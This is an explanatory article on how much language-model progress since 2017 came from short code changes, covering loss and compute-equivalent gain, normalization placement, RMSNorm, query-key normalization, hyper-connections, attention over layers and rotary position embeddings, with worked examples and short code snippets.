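# How much of language model progress since 2017 came from short code changes

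## What is a short code change, and how is progress measured?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all such models since 2017 share one design, the transformer. They have improved a great deal, partly because companies spent more to train larger models on more text with more chips, and partly because better methods reach the same quality with less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction had been halving roughly every eight months, much faster than computer hardware improves.

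Many of the better methods require only small code changes. Moving a normalization step to another place in the network takes a line or two, and changing how an optimizer updates the model may take no more. How much of the progress came from such edits rather than from scale depends on what counts as an edit and on the unit used to measure the gain.

### Next-token prediction and loss

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. The developer sets the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to random values and feeds in a sequence of text. For each token, the model computes a probability from the tokens before it. Backpropagation then calculates which direction to change each parameter to make the true text more probable. The optimizer is the rule that turns these directions, called gradients, into parameter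 updates. The cycle then repeats on new text.

The score for a single token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A true token with probability 1/2 costs one bit; one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Pretraining loss is the average over a stretch of T tokens, and lower is better:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Greene takes logarithms to base 2 and so counts in bits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses natural logarithms, which give nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising e to the loss in nats gives the perplexity. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

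Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 nats for the web text they used, and other teams' fits range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Better training can reduce only the part above the floor, called the reducible loss. The floor varies between bodies of text, and the loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so two models' losses can be compared only on the same text, split the same way.

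Frontier developers still use this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common measure for the industry and released figures for 13 of the company's models. All were tested on one fixed set of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

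### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb that almost everyone in the field now uses. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much again, so the total is 6 per parameter per token:

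training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The rule leaves out the part of the compute that grows with context length, which is small for wide networks and short contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in each of the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute, as long as the other two didn't limit the model. This means that each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for parameters. Developers can use fitted formulas of this type, called scaling laws, to predict the loss of a large model from a series of small models.

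### The LSTM and the transformer block

Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It is a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and uses each one to update a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each update needs the result of the one before, so LSTMs are poorly suited to chips that do thousands of operations at once. Information from a hundred tokens back must also survive a hundred updates of the same vector. Kaplan and colleagues saw the effect of this when they compared LSTMs with transformers of equal size. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

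In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence. Their network represents each token as a vector (512 numbers in the base version) and passes the vectors for all positions at once through a stack of identical blocks. They built it for translation, with one stack for the source sentence and another for the output. Most language models keep only the output stack, and their blocks each have two main parts.

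The attention layer moves information between positions. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

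Here d is the number of components in each key, 64 in the original. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict. Eight attention heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Attention connects any two positions in one step, however far apart they are, but the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Because a weighted average ignores order, the network needs a separate signal for position, so Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors.

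The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to bring it back to 512. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this layer is needed because attention is almost linear in its input, so stacking attention layers alone would add little. In a block of width w, the attention matrices hold about 4w² parameters and the feed-forward matrices 8w². A network of 48 blocks and width 1,600 therefore has 48 × 12 × 1,600², or about 1.5 billion, parameters.

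Around both layers run two simple devices. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the original information is not lost in a deep stack. Normalization rescales the resulting vector to a standard size, which keeps training stable. In the original order, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, describe it, the layer comes first, then the addition, then the normalization. With the component functions already written, a whole block is two lines of code:

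```
x = norm(x + attention(x))
x = norm(x + feed_forward(x))
```

After the last block, one more matrix and a softmax turn each vector into probabilities for the next token.

### What counts as short

A short code change is a modification to a model or its training that takes from one line to a few dozen lines to write, however long it took to find. One example is the division by √d in the attention formula. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the d components of queries and keys are independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to be larger when d is large. They suspected that large scores push the softmax to extremes where the gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls, so they divided the scores by √d.

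The length of a code change doesn't show how much work went into finding it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. One of them, RMSNorm, is a normalization step that doesn't subtract the mean. The experiments in its paper used 1.37 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than three times the 4 × 10¹⁹ that Barnett counts for the original transformer. These totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, since failed experiments are seldom published, but not on the compute the discoveries required, since, as Barnett points out, a more efficient team might have needed less. The totals also exclude people's time. The 2017 transformer paper credits one author with testing "countless model variants" and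 two others with spending long days on a new code library.

A short edit can also depend on a lot of code that other people wrote. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, mentions the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. In 2024 its entrants gained 9% in speed by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the library that runs the training. They only had to change a version number, but PyTorch's developers had to release a new version of a very large program. Similarly, FlashAttention computes the same attention output with less traffic to and from the chip's memory. A developer can switch it on in a line, but somebody had to write the low-level chip code that the line calls.

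The transformer is a borderline case. With a modern library, a programmer can write a bare attention layer and feed-forward layer in a few dozen lines, which would make replacing the LSTM a short code change. But Vaswani and colleagues replaced a whole architecture rather than adjusting one. Any estimate of what short changes achieved depends heavily on whether it includes the transformer.

### Compute-equivalent gain

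A 0.05-nat drop in loss means little to people who don't train models, so researchers convert it into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. Others soon applied it to pretraining. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2. Equivalently, the new method with 10²⁰ FLOPs reaches the same loss as the old method with 2 × 10²⁰.

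A change that halves the cost of training saves a lot of money, but it lowers the loss only slightly if compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093, so a twofold efficiency gain multiplies it by 2^−0.093, or 0.94, a drop of about 6%. If a model has a loss of 3.1 nats, of which 1.9 is irreducible, the remaining 1.2 falls to about 1.125 and the total to 3.025. Halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute. The exponent varies with the text and the tokenization. Gundlach and colleagues cite another team's fit of 0.154, which would make the drop 10%.

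Because the curve is so flat, small differences in loss, including errors, correspond to large differences in compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 nats with the random seed alone. For the model with a loss of 3.1, that is equivalent to about 20% of the compute, so an experimenter with one run per method cannot tell a gain of a factor of 1.1 from luck. Whether a difference looks negligible also depends on the unit. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a transformer's proportions hardly matter, because a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By their own scaling law, lowering the loss by 3% would take a model about one and a half times as large.

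The gain may also vary with size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this using two lines, redrawn here with loss on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the lines.

```
loss                          loss
 | \     \                     | \ .
 |  \     \                    |  \   .
 |   \     \                   |   \     .
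 |    \     \                  |    \       .
 |    new   old                |    new      old
 +---------------- compute     +------------------- compute
   constant gain                 scale-dependent gain
```

If the old and new methods' lines are parallel, a change that saves half the compute on a small model also saves half on a large one. Layer normalization seems to behave this way. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and its benefit appeared consistently across model sizes. If the new method's line is steeper, the saving grows with the compute budget. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that a better split of compute between parameters and data was worth a factor of 1.75 for models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and a factor of 4 for models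 the size of Google's PaLM (2022). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) allows for scale-dependent changes, which help little or even do harm at a small compute budget but improve results at a large one. A researcher who tests ideas only on small models would discard them. Such changes also make measured progress depend heavily on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. After a one-time switch to a method that improves faster with scale, the measured gain over the old method grows with every larger training run, even with no further code changes.

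### The sources of progress

Short code changes can affect several parts of training, and only some of the effects appear in a comparison of loss at equal FLOPs.

| Source | What changes | Lower loss at equal FLOPs? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers of the block and how they connect | Yes |
| Optimizer | The rule and schedule for updating parameters | Yes |
| Allocation of compute | The split between parameters and tokens | Yes |
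| Data | Which text the model trains on, and how clean it is | Partly; it depends on the test text |
| Systems software | How the chips carry out the same arithmetic | No; it saves time and money |
| Reinforcement learning | Further training that rewards successful answers | No; it comes after pretraining |
| Raw compute | The number of FLOPs | It is the quantity on the other axis |

Gains from systems software are easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and use drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone who credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold gain, and also counts the new chips at 60% when measuring growth in compute, counts the same improvement twice.

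The same essay tries to divide the whole gain among its sources for one case. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests that this roughly 600-fold reduction in cost came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the learning algorithm, 2.5 for systems work and 8 for better data. It presents these four numbers as a guess made to fit the total, but they show how a change in data can outweigh all the edits to the model without changing the total.

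Pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. Measuring code changes only by pretraining loss would miss this progress.

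## Why did the placement of residual connections and normalization matter?

In the 2017 transformer, normalization comes after the residual addition. Developers soon began to put it before the layer instead, and OpenAI used this order in GPT-2 (2019). If F stands for either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer, the two versions are:

```
x = norm(x + F(x))     # 2017 order, "post-norm"
x = x + F(norm(x))     # later order, "pre-norm"
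```

The edit moves one function call in each of the block's two lines. Pre-norm also needs an extra normalization after the last block, since the vector would otherwise reach the output matrix at whatever size it had grown to.

A change like this can let a model reach a given loss with less compute, which a compute-equivalent gain measures. It can also make a deep model trainable at all, or trainable without weeks of tuning. A compute-equivalent gain describes this second benefit badly because, if training diverges under the old method, no compute budget reaches the target loss and the ratio is undefined.

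### The direct path through the network

With pre-norm, the last block outputs the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the gradient by (I + J), where I is the identity matrix and J is the layer's derivative. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) shows that expanding the product of these factors always gives a term that is just I. Part of the gradient therefore reaches every layer unchanged, however deep the network.

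With post-norm, every normalization rescales this direct path too. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong and colleagues calculated the size of the vectors at initialization for a simplified transformer with one attention head, uniform attention and random inputs. If the vectors have d components, the vector entering the normalization after a feed-forward layer has an expected squared length of 1.5d, with d from the layer's input and d/2 from its output. Normalization brings the total back to d, so it multiplies the input's part by √(2/3), or about 0.82. After 12 blocks, the direct copy of the original vector has shrunk to about 9% of its size, even without counting the normalizations after attention.

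With pre-norm, the sum keeps growing. After l blocks its expected squared length is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. The final normalization divides the vector by its length, and backpropagation divides the gradient by the same number. For a network of L blocks, this gives the following bounds on the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix:

post-norm: at most of order d · √(ln d)

pre-norm: at most of order d · √(ln d / L)

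So the pre-norm bound falls as the network gets deeper, by a factor of 4 between 6 blocks and 96, while the post-norm bound stays the same. Xiong and colleagues checked this on translation models with 6 to 14 blocks in each stack, using ten random seeds. The gradient norm stayed at around 1.6 in the post-norm models but fell with depth in the pre-norm ones. Within a single post-norm model, the gradients shrank from the output towards the input, while in a pre-norm model they were about the same size throughout.

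### Training without warm-up

Large gradients in the last layers are a problem at the start of training, when a big parameter update can ruin the model. Vaswani and colleagues avoided this with learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and warm-up raises it linearly from almost zero over the first few thousand updates (4,000 in their case).

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the post-norm model needs learning-rate warm-up, using a German-to-English data set of about 153,000 sentence pairs. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A short warm-up of 500 updates gave 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005, but only 2.77 when they doubled the rate. Plain gradient descent also failed without warm-up, so Adam, the optimizer most people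 used, was not the only cause. The pre-norm model scored about 34 without warm-up.

Pre-norm made the model easier to train but did not improve its final quality. It did reach that quality sooner. At the same maximum learning rate, the pre-norm model after 9 passes through the data nearly matched the post-norm model after 15, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. On BERT, Google's 2018 text model, the pre-norm version took 500,000 updates to reach a loss that took the post-norm version 700,000. (The paper's sentence swaps the two names, but only this reading fits the 40% speed-up it reports.) However, the BERT comparison doesn't separate faster learning from easier training, because the pre-norm model trained at three times the learning rate, and the post-norm model diverged at that rate. At least some of the saved compute came from taking larger steps. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the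 gain from normalization on a small transformer at less than a factor of 2.

*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that attributes the instability to an "amplification effect" rather than to gradient size. A post-norm model depends more on what its layers add, relative to the direct path, than a pre-norm model does, so a small change in its parameters shifts the output further. A fix based on this explanation kept the 2017 order, and the post-norm models trained with it converged and outperformed pre-norm ones. If that result holds generally, moving the normalization call was a convenient way to get stable training, but not the only one.

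Warm-up also came back into use. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used pre-norm throughout and still warmed up for 5,000 updates by default. Its larger models were unstable at the highest learning rate without a long warm-up.

### RMSNorm

The original normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation σ. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that only the division matters and dropped the subtraction:

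LayerNorm(a) = g · (a − μ) / σ

RMSNorm(a) = g · a / √(mean of a²)

Here g is a learned scale for each component. For example, the vector (3, 1, −1, 5) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so LayerNorm with g = 1 gives (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). Its root mean square is 3, so RMSNorm gives (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). The two methods give the same result when the mean is zero.

On an English-to-German transformer, Zhang and Sennrich measured 248 seconds per 1,000 training steps with LayerNorm, 231 with RMSNorm and 210 with no normalization, though the model without normalization failed to train. RMSNorm thus removed a little under half the time that normalization added, or about 7% of the total, with BLEU scores equal or 0.2 higher. The paper's headline range of 7% to 64% also covers older recurrent networks, which normalize at every step through the text, and the 64% comes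 from a variant that estimates the root mean square from 6.25% of the components. The largest saving for RMSNorm itself was 41%, on a model that matches images to captions.

For a transformer, this edit saves a few percent of the running time and leaves the loss about the same. It may have a small drawback. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points out that nothing now keeps the mean fixed, which can make outputs less stable and increase their variation between layers. The paper also gives a way to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing the result when the normalization directly follows a matrix multiplication. Subtracting the mean is linear, so a developer can fold it into the matrix.

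### Query-key normalization

Pre-norm controls the size of the vector that enters the attention layer but not the size of the queries and keys that the layer computes from it. As training goes on, these can grow, and the attention scores grow with them. The softmax then puts almost all the weight on a single token. The division by √d in the 2017 formula only corrects for the size of the scores at the start. Google researchers met this problem when they trained an image transformer with 22 billion parameters, and fixed it by normalizing queries and keys before the dot product:

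```
q, k = norm(q), norm(k)
```

This works because a normalized vector with d components has length √d, so the dot product of two such vectors is at most d, and dividing by √d limits the score to √d. For a head with 64 components, the limit is 8. The learned scales in the normalization can raise this limit, but the score no longer grows just because the weight matrices do.

Wortsman and colleagues showed that researchers can study this failure in small models, where it also occurs at high learning rates. They trained pre-norm models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and recorded how far the final loss was from the best one. Without query-key normalization, training broke down at lower learning rates as models grew. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at 0.3. Making models deeper increased their sensitivity to the learning rate faster than making them wider.

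They also predicted a failure. In their runs, every model whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. A curve fitted to the smaller models implied that one with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that value at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it without query-key normalization, and it diverged. In a separate test, they forced the scores of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

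These experiments measured a wider range of usable learning rates, not a compute saving at a well-chosen rate. But the usable range narrows as models grow, so a developer without the line of code would have to find a new learning rate for each larger model, and would discover a bad choice only partway through the run.

### What pre-norm costs

In pre-norm, the growing sum of layer outputs keeps gradients stable but also weakens the deep layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1. After 100 layers, the sum has a length of about 10 if the vectors point in unrelated directions, or 100 if they all point the same way. The next layer adds only another vector of length 1, so it changes the sum relatively little. *Attention Residuals* reports that the sum grows in proportion to depth and calls the effect dilution. Later layers learn increasingly large outputs to keep any influence, and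 developers can delete a significant fraction of a trained model's layers with little harm. Training still uses 6 FLOPs per token for each parameter in those layers, so some of the compute is wasted.

Gradients can also become too small, because the final normalization divides them by the length of its input, which may increase with model size and learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues saw gradients come close to 10⁻⁸, a constant that the AdamW optimizer adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients are that small, the constant starts to shrink the updates. Changing this one constant to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

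Several repairs move the normalization again, or change how much weight the direct path gets. Each is still one line per layer:

| Design | Update | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm (OLMo 2) | x + norm(F(x)) | Fixes the size of what each layer adds |
| Both sides (Gemma 2) | x + norm(F(norm(x))) | Fixes the size of the layer's input and output |
| DeepNorm | norm(αx + F(x)) | Keeps the 2017 order but enlarges the direct path |
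| KEEL | norm(αx + F(norm(x))) | Adds a normalization before the layer to DeepNorm |
| ReZero | x + αF(x) | Uses no normalization; the model learns α |

The Allen Institute for AI combined the output norm with query-key normalization in its open OLMo 2 models to make training more stable. Normalizing each layer's output keeps layers from producing larger and larger vectors to outweigh one another, since every output starts at a standard size. Each output is still diluted, because the sum of a hundred standard-sized vectors is much larger than any one of them.

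DeepNorm and KEEL reduce the shrinkage that post-norm causes. With α = 3, the simplified calculation above gives a shrinkage factor of 0.97 per block, up from 0.82, and the share of the original vector that survives 12 blocks rises from 9% to 72%. SiameseNorm avoids the choice between pre-norm and post-norm by running two copies of the vector through the network, one with normalization after each addition and one without.

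A plain transformer fails without normalization, so designs that remove it have to control the size of the vectors another way. ReZero uses the learned factor α. Dynamic tanh (2025) replaces each normalization with tanh(αx), which squeezes large components towards 1 or −1 without computing an average over the vector.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which researchers proposed in 2024, widen the residual path itself. The network carries n parallel copies of each token's vector, called streams, usually four. If X is the matrix whose rows are the streams, each layer performs

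X' = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

H_pre mixes the four streams into one ordinary input for the layer, H_post spreads the layer's output back over them, and H_res lets the streams exchange information. The model computes these small matrices partly from the token. Most of the computation is in F, which works on a vector of the usual width, so the FLOPs barely change.

In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027 in a preliminary test, and that H_res alone accounted for 0.022 of this. But H_res also changes the signal on the direct path, which pre-norm leaves unchanged. If each of 60 layers amplifies the signal by 14%, together they amplify it about 2,600 times. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped at around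 step 12,000.

Their repair requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix can only average and redistribute the streams' values. If two streams hold 3 and 1 and the matrix swaps 10% between them, they become 2.8 and 1.2, and the total is still 4. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The program gets such a matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling columns and rows in turn, 20 times. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) objects that a finite number of rounds cannot guarantee the exact property, and Xie and colleagues did measure amplification of up to 1.6 rather than 1, though this is still far below 3,000.

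| 27-billion-parameter model | Pre-norm baseline | Hyper-connections | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement in these scores came from the extra streams, and the constraint mainly kept training stable. The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 below the baseline's. Kaplan and colleagues had found that changing the random seed alone can shift the loss by about that much, so a single run would be weak evidence. However, Xie and colleagues saw a similar advantage at 3 and 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek later used the method in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

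Whether this is a short code change is debatable. The equations fit in a few dozen lines, but with four streams, a simple implementation moves about 11 times as much data to and from memory on the residual path as an ordinary residual connection. Xie and colleagues wrote specialized code for the chips, recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, and rearranged communication between chips. With these changes, training took 6.7% longer than the baseline.

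### Attention over earlier layers

*Attention Residuals*, from the team behind the Kimi models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drops the plain sum. Each layer instead takes a weighted average of the original token vector and all earlier layers' outputs, with weights from a softmax, much as attention averages over earlier tokens:

input to layer l = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where α = softmax over i of (w_l · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

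Here v₀ is the token vector, vᵢ is the output of layer i, and w_l is one learned vector per layer. The RMSNorm prevents a layer from getting a large weight just because its output is large. All the w vectors start at zero, so training begins with equal weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the input doesn't grow with depth.

Large training runs split a model's layers among many chips, and sending every earlier output to every later chip uses a lot of bandwidth. The team's practical version therefore adds up the outputs within each of about eight groups of layers, as an ordinary residual connection would, and applies attention only to the group totals. Its published pseudocode is 38 lines long, including comments and the code for the block.

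The team trained models at five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters (those used to process a given token), with settings tuned for the pre-norm baseline. The grouped version had a lower loss at every size, by 0.020 to 0.026, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the fitted curves give a loss of 1.692 for the grouped version and 1.714 for the baseline, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. The two curves have almost the same slope, so the gain looks constant across scales. DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections did about equally well in the same series, but with roughly six times the memory traffic on the residual path.

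An ablation on a 16-block model suggests that access to earlier layers is not enough by itself, and that much of the benefit depends on how the model weights them. Full attention over layers, which uses token-dependent weights, lowered the loss from the baseline's 1.766 to 1.737. Replacing those weights with fixed ones raised it to 1.749. DenseFormer, an earlier design that also gives layers access to all previous outputs but with fixed weights, reached 1.767, no better than the baseline.

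In a larger test, the team trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size of the layers' outputs no longer climbed steadily with depth. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6 and the programming test HumanEval from 59.1 to 62.2. The largest gain was from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but it has only 198 questions, so the difference is about 15 answers. Generating text took up to 2% longer and training up to 4%, which reduces the gain of 1.25 to about 1.2 when measured in training time. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the improvement consistent but small.

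Another team has since adopted the grouped version, with four transformer blocks per group (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Moonshot used attention over layers in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, but that gain also reflects a new attention mechanism, sparser experts, and better data and training settings. If the 1.25-fold gain held at K3's size and the separate gains multiplied, attention over layers would account for about a quarter of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

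## What did rotary embeddings, gated layers and sparse experts add?

Besides moving normalizations and widening the residual path between layers, developers have changed the computations inside the layers. Most now rotate the queries and keys in attention to mark each token's position. In the feed-forward layer, most also multiply two projections of the input together, where the 2017 design had one. Many large models replace the feed-forward layer with dozens or hundreds of parallel networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The rotation, the multiplication and the rule for choosing experts each take a few lines of code, but the rule needs a lot of other software to be useful.

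### Rotating queries and keys

The 2017 transformer encodes position by adding sines and cosines, so the dot product of a query and a key mixes content with absolute position. The score for two words can therefore change when the whole sentence moves ten places along. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by multiplication instead of addition.

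Take a query and a key with two components each. The method rotates the query at position m by the angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ, where θ is a constant. If the query pointed in direction α and the key in direction β, they now point in directions α + mθ and β + nθ, and their lengths |q| and |k| haven't changed. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

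q · k after rotation = |q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The positions appear only as the difference m − n. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the same result in complex numbers, as the real part of q k* e^(i(m−n)θ), where k* is the conjugate of k.

For example, let θ be 30°, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3). With the query at position 3 and the key at position 1, the rotations are 90° and 30°, which give (−1, 2) and (−0.63, 3.10), with a dot product of 6.83. If both tokens move three places along, the rotated vectors are (−2, −1) and (−3.10, −0.63), and the dot product is still 6.83. If only the query moves, so that the distance grows from 2 to 5, the dot product falls to −1.83.

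Real attention heads have more components, so the method splits them into pairs and rotates each pair by its own angle. For a head with d components, pair j turns by 10,000^(−2j/d) radians per token, with j running from 0 to d/2 − 1. When d is 128, the fastest pair turns 57° per token and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of a text.

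In EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), Biderman and colleagues derive the method in the other direction, starting from the requirement that the score depend on position only through m − n. Setting m = n shows that the lengths of the vectors need not depend on position. Comparing neighbouring positions shows that the angle must grow by the same amount at each step, so the transformation is a rotation. RoPE is unusual in that its design came from a short argument and the experiments came afterwards.

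The core of the code is also short. Here `cos` and `sin` hold the cosines and sines of the angles for each position:

```
def rotate_half(x):
    x1, x2 = x.chunk(2, dim=-1)
    return torch.cat((-x2, x1), dim=-1)

q = q * cos + rotate_half(q) * sin
k = k * cos + rotate_half(k) * sin
```

This version pairs each component with the component half a vector away, which makes no difference because the model learns weights to suit whichever pairing is used. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, published complete versions that include the code for the angles. Without imports, comments and blank lines, the PyTorch version is 26 lines long and the version in JAX, another programming library, is 13.

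### What the rotation was worth

Biderman and colleagues had read Su's blog posts and tested the idea in their own code against two other methods. In learned absolute encoding, which OpenAI used in GPT-3, the model learns one vector per position and adds it to the token's embedding. In the relative encoding of Google's T5, the model learns a number for each distance between tokens and adds it to the attention score.

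| Final validation loss | Learned absolute | T5 relative | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, about 30 billion tokens | 2.809 | 2.801 | 2.759 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, about 8 billion tokens | 2.240 | 2.223 | 2.173 |

With rotary embeddings, the larger model learned about 30% faster than with learned absolute encoding and 10–20% faster than with T5's. The differences in loss, 0.042 to 0.067, are at least twice the variation that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the random seed. The differences are slightly bigger for the larger model, but the two rows also differ in text and training length, so we can't tell from them whether the gain grows with scale.

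Neither of these baselines is the 2017 method, which encoded position with sines and cosines. Gundlach and colleagues compared RoPE with that method on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44. They trained on sequences of only 128 tokens and expected the result to depend on that length. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.7.

Rotary embeddings add little arithmetic, but a model repeats it in every layer, whereas it adds the older position patterns only once. With optimized code, EleutherAI measured 1–3% extra running time. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* that developers often overlook this overhead. Splitting and rejoining vectors, as `rotate_half` does, makes poor use of chips built for matrix multiplication, so they rewrote the rotation as a matrix operation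 with the same result.

### Changing the frequencies for longer texts

When a model trains on 4,096 tokens at a time, its slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns through only 27°. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, the same pair would turn through 198°, an angle that never occurred in training, and attention may fail.

One repair is to slow every pair down. To go from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, a developer can divide all the angles by 4, which keeps the angles at the longest distance within the range used in training. But the fastest pair then turns 14° per token instead of the 57° the model was trained with, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published in 2023, slows the low-frequency pairs and preserves the high-frequency ones, according to a teaching page from VIPS. Raising the constant 10,000 in the formula has a similar effect. At 1,000,000,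 the fastest pair still turns 57° per token, while the slowest turns 93 times more slowly than before.

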